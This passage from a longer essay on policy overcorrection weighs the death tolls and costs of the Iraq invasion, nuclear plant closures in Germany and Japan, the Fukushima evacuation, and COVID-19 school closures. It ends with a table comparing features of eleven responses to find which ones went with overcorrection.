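| Hagopian and colleagues, about 2,000 households | 2003–2011 | 405,000 excess deaths (48,000–751,000) |

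Burnham's figure is probably much too high, since the Family Health Survey covered almost the same period with five times as many households and found about a quarter as many violent deaths. Critics also argued that Burnham's interviewers had worked too close to main streets, where bombings were more common. The Costs of War project at Brown University estimates that the war had directly killed roughly 280,000 to 315,000 people, including combatants, by 2023. About 4,500 of them were American troops.

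In late 2002 the White House budget director suggested that a war with Iraq might cost $50 billion to $60 billion. The Congressional Research Service counted $815 billion for Iraq operations through 2014. Brown University's Costs of War project puts the total at $2.9 trillion, including later fighting in Syria and the care of veterans until 2050.

### Proliferation and armed groups

The war's effect on other countries' weapons programs is unclear. Libya gave up its nuclear and chemical weapons programs in December 2003, and American agencies later judged that Iran had stopped designing a nuclear weapon that fall. Defenders of the war credit the invasion for these changes, but Libya had been negotiating for years to escape sanctions. North Korea's government said in April 2003 that the war showed the need for a powerful deterrent, and it tested a nuclear device in 2006. But it had been working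 toward one for decades and had left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty before the invasion.

The evidence that the invasion increased terrorism is much stronger. British intelligence chiefs had warned in February 2003 that it would. That May, the American occupation authority dissolved Iraq's army, which left several hundred thousand trained men without jobs. Some of them joined the insurgency. Looters emptied unguarded depots, including one where inspectors had sealed more than 300 tons of high explosives before the war. In 2006 American agencies concluded that the conflict was helping jihadist groups recruit.

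One of those groups, which pledged loyalty to al-Qaeda in 2004, grew into the Islamic State and captured Mosul, one of Iraq's largest cities, ten years later. The invasion contributed to its rise, as its leaders recruited former officers of Hussein's army, but so did Syria's civil war and the Iraqi government's treatment of Sunni Muslims. The group later organized or inspired attacks in Europe and the United States, so the invasion backfired as a measure against terrorism.

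## Closing nuclear plants for fear of accidents, 1986–2026

Deaths from closing nuclear plants are even harder to count than deaths in the Iraq war, because air pollution slightly shortens many lives and doctors cannot tell which patients would otherwise have lived longer. Researchers have to estimate the number by working out which fuels replaced nuclear power and how much harm those fuels did.

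Governments closed nuclear plants, or chose not to build them, to avoid accidents like those at Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. The Soviet government waited 36 hours before telling people near Chernobyl what had happened, and Carnegie Endowment (2026) writes that the public came to associate nuclear accidents with corruption and secrecy. Italians voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, and Italy had closed all its reactors by 1990. After Fukushima, Germany shut eight of its 17 reactors almost at once, and Japan gradually shut all of its reactors. Both countries then burned more coal or gas than they would have with the reactors running, which carried its own risks.

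### Deaths per unit of electricity

Our World in Data's *What are the safest and cleanest sources of energy?* compares fuels by deaths per terawatt-hour (TWh), about as much electricity as 150,000 people in the European Union use in a year. Coal causes about 25 deaths per TWh, gas 3 and nuclear power 0.03. The coal and gas deaths come mainly from air pollution. The rates for both fuels are from a 2007 study of European plants, and newer research suggests worldwide rates could be four to nine times as high.

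The nuclear death rate is based on assumed death tolls of 433 for Chernobyl and 2,314 for Fukushima. Dividing their total by the 96,876 TWh that nuclear plants produced from 1965 to 2021 gives 0.03 deaths per TWh. The evacuation, rather than radiation, caused nearly all the Fukushima deaths, so it accounts for more than 80% of the nuclear death rate.

The figure of 433 leaves out most of the cancers that very small doses might cause among millions of people. To estimate these, researchers usually use the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that the risk of cancer is proportional to the dose, however small. By a common estimate, a dose of one sievert raises a person's chance of dying of cancer by about five percentage points. If ten million people each receive a thousandth of a sievert, the model therefore predicts 500 deaths, though there will be none if such small doses are harmless.

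*What if Chernobyl had been a coal burning power plant* (2026), by the pro-nuclear campaign group WePlanet DACH, calls such projections extremely uncertain because the evidence of harm is ambiguous below about 0.1 sieverts. But David Richardson and colleagues (2023) followed about 310,000 nuclear workers and found that cancer deaths rose with dose even in that range. Leaving out deaths from low doses altogether would be too favorable to nuclear power.

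Published projections of deaths from Chernobyl vary widely. In 2005, a group of UN agencies projected up to 4,000 deaths among the most exposed people. Elisabeth Cardis and colleagues (2006) projected 16,000 across Europe by 2065, and a report that year for Green members of the European Parliament projected up to 60,000. The table shows the nuclear death rate recalculated with each projection, keeping the toll for Fukushima the same.

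| Assumed deaths from Chernobyl | Nuclear deaths per TWh |
|---|---|
| 433 | 0.03 |
| 4,000 | 0.07 |
| 16,000 | 0.19 |
| 60,000 | 0.64 |

Under the highest projection of Chernobyl deaths, nuclear power is more than 20 times as deadly as under the lowest, but still only about a fifth as deadly as gas. Chernobyl would have had to kill about 290,000 people for nuclear power to match gas, and 2.4 million for it to match coal. The death toll of a closure therefore depends much more on which fuel replaces nuclear power than on how deadly low doses of radiation are.

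### From closed reactors to a death count in Germany

In 2000 Germany's government agreed with the power companies to phase out nuclear power, and it later set a deadline of about 2022. Angela Merkel's government then extended the reactors' lives into the 2030s. After the Fukushima accident, about 250,000 people joined protests against nuclear power, and by the end of May 2011 Merkel had returned to the 2022 deadline.

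*The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2020) examined the ten reactors that closed between 2011 and 2017. Germany more than doubled its renewable capacity over the same period, so comparing the years before and after would have been misleading. The researchers trained a computer model on hourly records to predict each power plant's output from demand, fuel prices and renewable output. They ran the model with the reactors closed and with them open, and treated the difference as the effect of the closures.

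The closures removed an average of 53.2 TWh of nuclear electricity a year. Multiplying the replacement power by the death rates above gives a rough death toll. The calculation assumes that lignite, a dirtier kind of coal, supplied the replacement power that hard coal, gas and imports did not, and it uses the ordinary coal death rate for lignite.

| Replacement | Extra TWh a year | Deaths per TWh | Deaths a year |
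|---|---|---|---|
| Hard coal | 28.5 | 25 | 713 |
| Lignite (assumed) | 6.2 | 25 | 155 |
| Gas | 8.3 | 3 | 25 |
| Net imports | 10.2 | Not counted | – |
| Total | 53.2 | | About 890 |

By the same method, the reactors would have caused about two deaths a year, or 34 with the highest projection for Chernobyl.

Jarvis and his co-authors used more detailed data and estimated more than 1,100 deaths a year. They calculated how much more sulfur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and soot each plant released, about 12% more in total. They then applied estimates of the health damage caused by pollution from nearby coal plants. Those estimates came from groups that campaign against coal, so the researchers also tried a method that didn't use them.

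For this second method, they measured how pollution at monitoring stations rose when nearby plants produced more electricity. A study of more than 350,000 Europeans had found that death rates were 7% higher where the air held five more micrograms of fine particles per cubic meter. If six million people live near the plants, 66,000 of them die in a normal year, and the closures add half a microgram, deaths would rise by about 0.7%, or 450 a year. The researchers' figures imply about 540, which is probably too low because they counted only people within 20 kilometers of a plant, and pollution travels much farther.

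These deaths are statistical estimates, like the cancers predicted for Chernobyl, and anyone who dismisses one estimate for that reason should hesitate to accept the other. But the evidence on air pollution is stronger because it comes from studies of people breathing ordinary city air. The radiation model relies heavily on atomic bomb survivors, many of whom received much larger doses.

Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) put the total cost of the phase-out at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, down from $12 billion in their 2020 draft. Most of the cost still came from deaths. WePlanet's *The German Nuclear Phase-Out*, also by campaigners for nuclear power, gives a total of 24,000 deaths. At 1,100 deaths a year, the toll from 2011 to 2025 would be about 16,000. Even that may be too high, because Germany has burned much less coal in recent years, so each lost TWh of nuclear power has probably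 done less harm.

### Whether renewable power filled the gap

Supporters of the phase-out argue that it sped up the growth of wind and solar power, which could replace the reactors. Jarvis and his colleagues tested this by assuming that Germany would have produced 30 TWh less renewable power by 2017 if the reactors had stayed open. Under that assumption, the estimated damage from air pollution fell by only about an eighth. Deschenes reports in *Out of phase* that coal and imports were still the main replacements when the researchers extended the data to 2019.

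Germany also burned coal throughout this period, so each new wind farm could have replaced a coal plant if it had not been needed to replace a reactor. The objection holds only if voters would have refused to pay for much of the wind and solar power without the promise to close the reactors. That is possible, because the same political movement had campaigned for both, but no study has shown how much renewable power depended on that promise.

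### How likely an accident would have to be

The phase-out also had a benefit, because a closed reactor is much less likely to have a major accident. Jarvis and his colleagues calculated how likely such an accident would have to be to justify the closures. At $12 billion a year, closing the reactors ten years early would cost about $250 billion over 21 years. The highest estimate of the cost of Fukushima was about $750 billion. The closures would therefore break even if the chance of an accident that costly in Germany over those 21 years was one in three. At the lowest cost in the published version, €3 billion a year, the chance would have to be about one in ten.

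The actual chance of an accident in Germany as costly as Fukushima was probably below 1%. One estimate gives an even chance of at least one such accident somewhere in the world within 60 to 150 years, and Germany had less than 4% of the world's reactors.

The strongest reply is that past accidents are a poor guide to the worst possible one. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, collected records of 174 nuclear accidents and found that Fukushima alone accounted for 60% of the total damage. Above a certain size, the chance of an accident costing more than x fell roughly in inverse proportion to x^0.55. With an exponent below 1, the average loss does not stabilize as more accidents occur, because one new disaster can cause more damage than all the earlier ones combined.

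The losses from an accident are limited by what there is to destroy. If the chance of an accident were 1%, it would have to cost $25 trillion, about six times Germany's annual output, for the closures to break even, or $7 trillion at the lowest estimate of the closures' cost. An accident that made a major city uninhabitable might approach the lower figure, so a very cautious government could defend the closures by assuming the lowest cost and a nearly worst-case accident. Wheatley and his co-authors did not draw that conclusion, and they warned that attention to nuclear accidents could hide the much larger number of deaths from air pollution.

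Reactors also leave waste that stays dangerous for many thousands of years. Engelsberg Ideas' *Chernobyl and the price of nuclear hubris* notes that the area around Chernobyl alone holds 21,000 spent fuel assemblies. But Germany needed somewhere to store its existing waste whether or not it closed the reactors early. Jarvis and his colleagues raised the usual estimate of waste and accident costs tenfold and still found that the closures saved only $2 billion a year. The risk that civilian technology will help a country build nuclear weapons is a better argument against exporting reactors and fuel plants than against running old reactors in Germany, which had long since renounced such weapons.

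War is harder to include in these calculations. Russia seized Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia plant in 2022, and Budjeryn's *Atoms for Peace and Atoms for War* (2026) describes the dangers Russian forces have created for civilian reactors as unprecedented. In February 2025 a Russian drone made a hole in the shelter over the ruined Chernobyl reactor. International inspectors later found that the shelter could no longer reliably contain radioactive material, according to Reason's *Chernobyl was a communist disaster not a nuclear one* (2026). Peacetime accident rates are a poor guide to this danger, and countries that may be invaded should give it more weight.

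Germany had good reason to inspect its reactors after Fukushima, which had shown that regulators in a rich democracy could badly underestimate a hazard. But German plants faced no comparable tsunami, and a leading medical journal had published the death rates for coal in 2007. The government could have used the same wind and solar power to replace coal plants first and reactors later. Given the evidence available in 2011, closing the reactors first was an overcorrection.

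### Electricity prices and winter deaths in Japan

Before the accident at Fukushima, Japan got more than a quarter of its electricity from nuclear power. Afterwards, power companies replaced it with imported fuel and raised their prices, by as much as 38% in some regions. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi (2019) examined whether people then heated their homes less and died of cold.

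Some regions had relied on nuclear power much more than others, so electricity prices rose by different amounts across regions. The researchers used these differences to estimate how price affected electricity use, and how deaths on very cold days changed as prices rose. They attributed at least 1,280 extra deaths from 2011 to 2014 to higher prices in 21 large cities, which held 28% of the population. If people elsewhere reacted similarly, the national total would be about 4,600.

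This result holds only if deaths on cold days would otherwise have changed by the same amount in regions with large and small price increases, which is plausible but not certain. The government was also urging people to save electricity, most strongly where shortages were worst. Guojun He and Takanao Tanaka later found that these campaigns increased deaths on very hot days because people used less air conditioning. The campaigns, rather than prices, may likewise have caused some of the winter deaths. Either way, the shortage of nuclear power was a major cause. The estimate leaves out any deaths from the additional air pollution.

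Japan could not have avoided all of this harm, because regulators had good reason to close reactors while they checked the defenses against earthquakes and tsunamis. The avoidable part came from keeping safe reactors closed after regulators could have finished the checks. The study does not separate the avoidable harm from the rest.

### Reactors that nobody built after Chernobyl

A far larger estimate concerns plants that were never built. In a preliminary paper, *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024) compared the growth in operating reactors before and after Chernobyl in 34 countries. After 1986 the average country added 0.3 fewer reactors a year, which comes to 389 fewer reactors across all 34 countries over 38 years. The researchers then used satellite measurements to see how much air pollution over the nearest city fell when a new nuclear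 plant opened. They calculated that each additional plant would have saved about 816,000 years of life, for a total of 318 million.

That total depends on the assumption that, without Chernobyl, reactor construction would have continued at its earlier pace until 2024, which is unlikely. Reactors take many years to build, so those that opened in the late 1980s were decided on in the 1970s. American power companies placed an order in 1978, after costs had risen and growth in demand had slowed, and then placed no more for decades. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* treats the accident as only one cause of the industry's decline. The calculation also multiplies a number of reactors by the benefit of a whole plant, although many plants have several reactors.

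Makarin and his colleagues warn against taking the total literally. Their evidence that Chernobyl strengthened opposition to nuclear power is more convincing. In Britain, members of Parliament sponsored by mining unions began making many more speeches against nuclear power after the accident, while those sponsored by other unions did not. In the United States, politicians who received more money from fossil fuel companies were more likely to vote against nuclear power after the accident, but not before it.

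The halt in construction may also have made the remaining plants more dangerous. The researchers estimate that the average reactor in democracies became almost four years older relative to those in other countries, and older reactors have had more accidents. The response would have backfired only if this extra risk was greater than the risk from the new reactors that were never built, which the study did not test.

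### The Fukushima evacuation

Evacuating the area around Fukushima was a separate decision from closing reactors, and it killed people more directly. About 160,000 people left their homes. Local authorities have attributed some 2,300 deaths in Fukushima Prefecture, mostly of elderly people, to the effects of displacement, including exhaustion and interrupted medical care.

Some of the displaced people who died in Fukushima would have died anyway, and the earthquake and tsunami had also driven people from their homes. But authorities in nearby Miyagi and Iwate prefectures, where the tsunami killed many more people, attributed a total of only about 1,400 deaths to displacement. This suggests that the nuclear evacuation caused a large share of the deaths among displaced people in Fukushima.

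Shuhei Nomura and colleagues (2013) studied 328 residents of five nursing homes that had to evacuate. Their death rate after the accident was 2.7 times as high as before. The increase varied greatly between homes and did not depend on how far the residents traveled, so the preparation and care they received probably mattered more than the distance.

John Ten Hoeve and Mark Jacobson (2012) estimated that the evacuation had prevented at most 245 deaths from radiation. They used the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that even small doses carry some risk. Even if the evacuation caused only half of the 2,300 deaths, it killed more than four people for each one it could have saved.

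Philip Thomas and colleagues (2017) asked when long-term relocation was worthwhile. Their method, the J-value, divides the cost of a safety measure by the most it would be reasonable to spend on the extra life expectancy it provides. A result above 1 means the measure costs too much. They concluded that relocation had been justified for 9% to 22% of the 335,000 people moved after Chernobyl, and for nobody after Fukushima. People in the worst-affected Japanese town would have lost less than three months of life expectancy by staying, while the average Londoner loses about four and a half months to air pollution.

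These calculations use radiation measurements that officials did not have in March 2011. Reactor buildings were exploding, and nobody knew how much more radiation would escape. Telling healthy people nearby to leave for a few days was a sensible precaution. Moving frail patients before anyone had arranged care for them was much harder to defend, since many could have sheltered indoors until suitable transport arrived. The government also overcorrected by keeping some towns closed for years after measurements had shown that the remaining risk was small, although some residents would have stayed away regardless.

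### Restarts and reversals in 2025 and 2026

Germany closed its last three reactors in April 2023, a few months later than planned because Russia had cut off most of its gas. In January 2026 Chancellor Friedrich Merz called the phase-out a serious strategic mistake, but the owners were already dismantling the plants.

Belgium's parliament repealed the country's phase-out law in May 2025. Three old reactors still closed that year, while two newer ones received permission to run until 2035. Taiwan closed its last reactor, also in May 2025. In August, about 74% of voters in a referendum supported restarting it if regulators found it safe, but turnout was too low for the result to count.

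In January 2026, the owner of Japan's Fukushima plant restarted a reactor for the first time since the accident. An alarm forced the reactor, at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa on the northwest coast, to stop within a day, and it started again in February. Japan could restart this reactor and 14 others because their owners had maintained them while they were idle.

Most governments changed course because they wanted secure supplies of electricity and lower carbon emissions, not because they had new estimates of accident risk. Deschenes noted in 2022 that the war in Ukraine was drawing attention to the danger of depending on imported fuel, as Fukushima had to that of reactors.

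## Epidemic models and school closures, 2020–2021

By March 16, 2020, COVID-19 had killed 6,470 people and reached 146 countries, so governments knew the danger was real, whereas with swine flu in 1976 they had to guess. People have since argued about how much governments should have restricted daily life, and for how long. School closures are especially hard to judge because children faced little danger from the virus and lost months of learning.

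### The Imperial College projections

That same day, Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues at Imperial College London projected that about 510,000 people in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States would die if neither governments nor individuals responded to the virus. Their report, *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* (2020), called this scenario unlikely because people would probably change their behavior without being told to.

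The team simulated individuals who met at home, at school, at work and in the wider community. In the model, each infected person at first infected 2.4 others on average, and the virus eventually reached 81% of the population and killed 0.9% of those infected. For Britain's 65 million people, those rates imply about 475,000 deaths, close to the model's more detailed result. The plausible range for the fatality rate was 0.4% to 1.4%, which by itself would put British deaths between about 230,000 and 790,000.

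The team then compared mitigation, which slows an epidemic but lets it run its course, with suppression, which shrinks it by keeping the average number of people each case infects below one.

| Scenario for Great Britain | Projected deaths |
|---|---|
| No response at all | 510,000 |
| Mitigation for three months: isolating cases, quarantining their households, distancing for people over 70 | About 250,000 |
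| The same, with schools and universities closed | About 350,000–360,000 |
| Suppression for two years: isolating cases, quarantining their households, distancing for everyone when cases are high | 85,000–98,000 |
| The same, with schools and universities also closed when cases are high | 8,700–39,000 |

In the model, adding a three-month school closure to mitigation led to about 100,000 more deaths, because the closure left more people who could catch the virus in a second wave once restrictions ended. Under suppression, closing schools cut deaths by 60% to 90%, but only if governments were ready to reimpose restrictions repeatedly until a vaccine arrived, which could take 18 months or more. The team estimated that distancing would have to be in force for at least two-thirds of that time.

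To get these results, the team assumed that children spread the virus as much as adults do and that people have twice as many contacts in schools as elsewhere, a figure it chose to match past flu pandemics. It did not weigh the economic or ethical harm of either strategy, though it warned that the harm from suppression would be enormous.

### Projected and actual deaths

The United Kingdom recorded more than 235,000 deaths involving COVID-19 by the end of 2023, according to The Week's *UK’s COVID lockdown delay led to 23 000 excess deaths inquiry concludes* (2025). The United States recorded more than 1.1 million. Each total is about half the "do nothing" projection for that country, and critics have cited the gap as proof that the modelers exaggerated.

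The gap between forecast and actual deaths can't prove that the team overstated the danger, because governments closed businesses, people stayed home, and from December 2020 vaccines protected many who had not yet caught the virus. A fairer test is to compare the deaths with the scenarios that included restrictions. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), an official investigation led by the former judge Heather Hallett, reported that 35,206 care home residents in England and Wales had died with COVID-19 by February 2022, around a fifth of all such deaths there. That implies about 175,000 deaths in two years. The team's highest figure for suppression, under its most pessimistic assumption about how fast the virus spread, was 120,000. This comparison is also imperfect, because Britain did not follow the simulated policy and later variants spread faster than the original virus, but it gives no sign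 that the team overstated the danger.

Sweden provides better evidence for the critics. Jasmine Gardner and colleagues used a similar model in April 2020 to project tens of thousands of Swedish deaths by July under the country's fairly loose rules. About 5,500 people died. Sweden's death rate was still several times that of Denmark or Norway, but Swedes had reduced their contacts far more than the model assumed. Such models can therefore exaggerate the effect of compulsory measures, because people would have taken some of the same precautions without them.

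Other critics attacked the quality of the Imperial team's code. Ferguson, Nedjati Gilani and Laydon later released a version as *CovidSim Report 9*, and an independent checker certified it. The certification shows that others could reproduce the tables, but not that the assumptions were right.

### The decision to close schools

On March 16 the central view among the British government's scientific advisers was that closing schools was one of the less effective single measures, according to minutes cited by Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, in a statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry. Ferguson and colleagues had found that school closure alone would reduce deaths by only 2% to 4%. But infections were rising much faster than officials had realized, and on March 18 ministers announced that schools would close to all but the children of essential workers and some vulnerable children.

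Officials began planning for school closures only a day beforehand, according to evidence reported in the BBC's *One day of planning went into Covid school closures, inquiry hears*. No government in the UK assessed in detail how the closures would affect children.

Closing schools was nevertheless reasonable in March 2020. Hospitals in northern Italy were overwhelmed, nobody knew how much children spread the virus, and a closure of a few weeks could be reversed. The case for keeping them closed depended on what governments learned next.

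### Whether closures slowed the virus

Researchers have struggled to measure the effect of the first closures because most governments closed schools, offices and restaurants within days of one another. Katherine Auger and colleagues (2020) compared American states that closed schools at different stages of their outbreaks and linked closure with a 62% relative decline in new cases per week. Much of that decline may have come from the other measures and from people's own caution. Kentaro Fukumoto and colleagues (2021) compared Japanese towns that closed their schools in spring 2020 with similar towns that did not, and found no effect, though Japan had few cases at the time.

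Sweden allowed a cleaner comparison because it moved students over about 16 to online classes but kept schools for younger children open. Jonas Vlachos and colleagues (2021) compared families and teachers on either side of the age cutoff. Open schools spread the virus, but the main danger was to staff. Parents of children in open schools had 17% higher odds of a confirmed infection, and teachers in open schools were about twice as likely to be infected as those who taught online.

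Sebastian Walsh and colleagues (2021) reviewed 40 studies of school closures and reopenings from around the world. Among the more reliable studies of closures, half found no effect on transmission and half found reductions of up to 60%. Of four more reliable studies of reopening, three found no increase in transmission.

Evidence from later in 2020 is better because schools and other places reopened at different times. German states ended their summer holidays on different dates, and Ingo Isphording and colleagues found no rise in infections when classes resumed with masks and other precautions. In Michigan and Washington State, Dan Goldhaber and colleagues found that in-person teaching increased the spread of the virus mainly where it was already common.

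Defenders of closures can rightly reply that even a small effect matters when an epidemic is near its tipping point. Suppose each case infects 1.05 others and closing schools cuts that by 10%. After ten rounds of infection, or about two months, 1,000 new cases per round would become about 570 instead of 1,630. But the same arithmetic applies to closing bars or asking office staff to work from home. Governments had to choose the measures that did the least harm for a given reduction in spread, and closing schools did a great deal of harm.

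### How much children lost

The harm to learning is much better documented than the effect on transmission. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence on learning* (Betthäuser, Bach-Mortensen and Engzell) combined 42 studies from 15 countries and found that students had fallen behind by an average of 0.14 standard deviations, with a likely range of 0.10 to 0.17. Children normally gain about 0.4 standard deviations in a school year, so they lost about 35% of a year's learning. The loss was larger in math than in reading, and larger for poorer children. A second meta-analysis, *The impact of Covid-19 on student achievement* (Di Pietro, 2023), put the average loss at 0.19 standard deviations, or nearly half a year's learning.

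These figures measure the effect of the whole pandemic on learning, including illness and family stress. Betthäuser and colleagues had planned to test whether longer closures did more damage but lacked detailed enough records, though the studies in their review differ widely.

| Country | Effect on learning (standard deviations) | Approximate months of school |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | +0.07 | 2 gained |
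| Denmark | +0.02 | Less than 1 gained |
| Brazil | −0.31 | 8 lost |
| Mexico | −0.54 | 14 lost |
| South Africa | −0.65 | 16 lost |

Denmark reopened schools for younger children in mid-April 2020, after about a month, though it closed them again the following winter. Most Mexican schools stayed closed from March 2020 until August 2021. Length of closure is an obvious explanation for the difference in learning losses, but Mexican children were also poorer and less likely to have a computer at home. The Danish and Swedish studies also tested only reading, a subject in which losses were smaller on average than in math.

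Comparisons within a country avoid some of these problems. In the Brazilian state of São Paulo, some towns let high schools partly reopen in late 2020 and others did not. Guilherme Lichand and colleagues (2022) found that students learned more where schools could reopen, even though only a few weeks of the school year remained.

Goldhaber, Kane and colleagues (2022) studied test scores from 2.1 million American students. In schools that taught remotely for most of 2020–21, students lost about 22 weeks of learning if the school was high-poverty and 13 weeks if it was low-poverty. Where schools mostly stayed open, the math gap between high- and low-poverty schools did not widen. Remote teaching was therefore probably a major reason poor children fell further behind.

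Many students have still not caught up. In national test results published in January 2025, American eighth graders scored 8 points lower in math than in 2019, with no improvement since 2022. Fourth graders had regained some of their loss in math. The next month, the Education Recovery Scorecard, a project at Harvard and Stanford, reported that the average student was nearly half a grade level behind 2019. About 14% of the richest tenth of districts had recovered in both math and reading, compared with 4% of the poorest tenth. But reading scores kept falling after schools reopened, and some scores had been falling before the pandemic, so closures cannot be the only cause.

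Closures also kept children away from teachers who might have noticed abuse. The UK inquiry reported that incidents of death or serious harm to infants under one rose by 31% in England from April to September 2020, compared with the same months of 2019. Infants do not attend school, so that increase is better evidence about lockdown as a whole than about school closures, though a comparison of two six-month periods can't establish the cause.

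### Why some schools stayed closed

England partly reopened its schools in June 2020 and fully reopened them that autumn, then closed them to most children again from January to March 2021. The second closure was easier to justify than a long closure in 2020 would have been. The more contagious Alpha variant was spreading quickly, and vaccination had begun, so an infection delayed by two months might never happen. By then, officials also had good evidence that closures harmed children's learning. Per Engzell and colleagues had reported in late 2020 that Dutch children made little or no progress during eight weeks at home. *The heterogeneity of Covid-19 learning loss across Italian primary and middle schools* puts that loss at 0.08 standard deviations, or two months.

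Closures lasted much longer elsewhere. Uganda's schools did not fully reopen until January 2022, and many American districts taught remotely for most of a year while nearby restaurants served customers indoors. By the summer of 2020, Denmark and other countries had shown that schools could reopen without a surge when infections were low. Keeping primary schools closed in those conditions while allowing adults to socialize was an overcorrection, given the evidence available.

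One reason was that few governments had said what would end a closure. Ferguson and colleagues had simulated a policy in which schools closed when weekly intensive-care cases passed a set number, such as 100, and reopened when cases fell below a lower one, such as 50. But according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*, none of the UK's four governments had a strategy for when or how to leave the first lockdown. Without such a rule, people who wanted to reopen schools had to show that it was safe, even if no one had shown that closure was still working.

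Children were harmed most by the closures, and they had the least influence over them and the least to gain. The Imperial team estimated that 0.002% of infected children under 10 would die, compared with 9.3% of infected people over 80. Teachers, who faced a real risk, had unions to represent them. Michael Hartney and Leslie Finger (2022) found that local party loyalties and the strength of teachers' unions predicted American districts' reopening plans better than the severity of the local outbreak did. Michael Gove, a senior British minister at the time, told the UK's Covid-19 inquiry that the government "did not pay enough attention" to the effect on children, according to the Children's Rights Alliance for England's *Children in the Covid-19 Inquiry Module 2 Report*.

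Officials may also have been reluctant to admit error, because a government that had told parents schools were dangerous could not easily tell them a few months later that the danger was small. This is plausible but hard to test. Norway's prime minister, Erna Solberg, publicly questioned in May 2020 whether closing schools had been necessary, but her government had already reopened them. Germany's health minister, Karl Lauterbach, called his country's long closures a mistake only in 2023.

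### What the inquiries found

The UK inquiry's main criticism was that the government acted "too little, too late". It concluded that the lockdown of March 23, 2020 should have begun a week earlier, which would have reduced deaths in England's first wave by 48%, or about 23,000. That estimate comes from a model by Edward Knock and colleagues, many of them at Imperial College, so anyone who rejects the March projections because they came from a model has the same reason to doubt it. The estimate also assumes that people would have obeyed an earlier order just as well.

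The inquiry rejected the claim that imposing the lockdown was wrong, but it also found that the governments had failed to consider foreseeable harm to children and other vulnerable people. Hallett concluded that the lockdown might have been shorter or unnecessary if milder restrictions had begun sooner, while cases were few, and that a short lockdown in early autumn 2020 might have prevented the longer one in November. She also recommended a law requiring the government to assess how its decisions in England would affect children.

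In 2022, Sweden's official commission supported the country's reliance on voluntary measures but said that the government should have acted earlier and more forcefully in the first wave. In the United States, a Republican-led House committee concluded in 2024 that science had never justified prolonged school closures. Studies of transmission had mixed results and do not support a claim that strong.

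The UK inquiry's report on the care sector, published in October 2026, found that officials had treated social care as an "afterthought" at the start of the pandemic. It also found that restrictions on visits to care homes had done "immense" harm, according to *What we learned from Covid Inquiry report on social care* (Marsden, 2026). Residents had been among those most at risk from the virus, so they suffered both from too little protection and from the measures meant to protect them. The inquiry's report on children and young people is due in the first half of 2027.

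## Which features went with overcorrection

Eight of the responses described so far were at least partly overcorrections, because officials went further or carried on longer than the evidence justified. Three were not: the new varieties of wheat and rice, the voluntary contraception program in Matlab, and the Montreal Protocol. Comparing the two groups can suggest which features make overcorrection more likely, though eleven cases are too few to prove that any of them do.

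The features need narrow definitions, or nearly every large policy would have all of them. A response was coercive if people who refused faced force, punishment or the loss of something they needed. It was irreversible if officials could not undo the step itself, such as an operation or an invasion. It served an earlier agenda if officials already wanted the measure, or something it would bring, for other reasons. Officials ignored a risk trade-off if they did little about a harmful side effect they could have foreseen. "Disputed" means historians disagree or the record is mixed or thin. The last three rows show the responses that were not overcorrections.

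| Response | Coercion | Irreversible step | Proxy target | No review point | One model or source | Earlier agenda | Harm to people without a say | Ignored trade-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sterilization in India | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Disputed | Yes | Yes |
| One-child policy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Swine flu vaccination | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Disputed |
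| Later year 2000 checks | No | No | No | Yes | No | Disputed | No | No |
| American missile buildup | No | No | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Yes | Disputed | Yes |
| Invasion of Iraq | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| German reactor closures | No | Disputed | No | Yes | No | Yes | Disputed | Yes |
| Long school closures | Disputed | No | No | Yes | Disputed | Disputed | Yes | Yes |
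| New wheat and rice | No | No | No | Disputed | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Contraception in Matlab | No | No | No | Disputed | No | Disputed | No | Disputed |
| Montreal Protocol | No | No | No | No | No | Disputed | Yes | Disputed |

Several of these marks could reasonably be reversed. For example, the one-child policy's planned 30-year term might count as a review point, although China's leaders kept the policy after the term ended.

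### What separates the two groups

The next table counts only the clear "yes" marks. The last column gives the probability that, if a feature's "yes" marks were randomly reassigned among the eleven cases, at least as many overcorrections would have a "yes" as actually do.

| Feature | Overcorrections (of 8) | Other responses (of 3) | Chance of a split at least this uneven |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review point | 7 | 0 | 2% |
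| Irreversible step | 4 | 0 | 21% |
| Ignored trade-off | 6 | 1 | 28% |
| Coercion | 3 | 0 | 34% |
| Earlier agenda | 5 | 1 | 42% |
| Proxy target | 2 | 0 | 51% |
| One model or source | 1 | 0 | 73% |
| Harm to people without a say | 4 | 2 | 88% |

Only the lack of a review point seems to go with overcorrection, and that result depends on three disputed marks. If all three were "yes", meaning no review point, the Montreal Protocol would be the only response with one, and the probability of the pattern arising by chance would rise from 2% to 27%. Most government programs probably have no fixed review either. If 80% of them lack one, about six of any eight would lack one whether or not they were overcorrections.

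The timing of events is better evidence than the count. American officials kept building missiles after satellites had shown that the Soviets were far behind, and many school districts stayed closed after Denmark had reopened safely. China's birth-planning agency rejected a census that showed very low fertility. In each case, officials had the evidence but no deadline for acting on it. The ozone treaty required regular reviews, which led to repeated changes in policy. Those changes mostly tightened the limits, so the treaty is weaker evidence that reviews can scale back an excessive response.

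Coercion and irreversible steps seem to affect how harmful an overcorrection is more than how likely it is. The three overcorrections with both features, in India, China and Iraq, were among the most harmful. The excessive year 2000 checks had neither and mainly wasted money. England's compulsory smallpox vaccination was also coercive and irreversible, but for decades its benefits probably outweighed its harm. In the decision rule given earlier, these features raise H, the harm the response does, so officials need stronger evidence before they act.

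Proxy targets appear clearly in only two cases, India and China, but they explain much of the overcorrection there because officials who missed them could lose their jobs.

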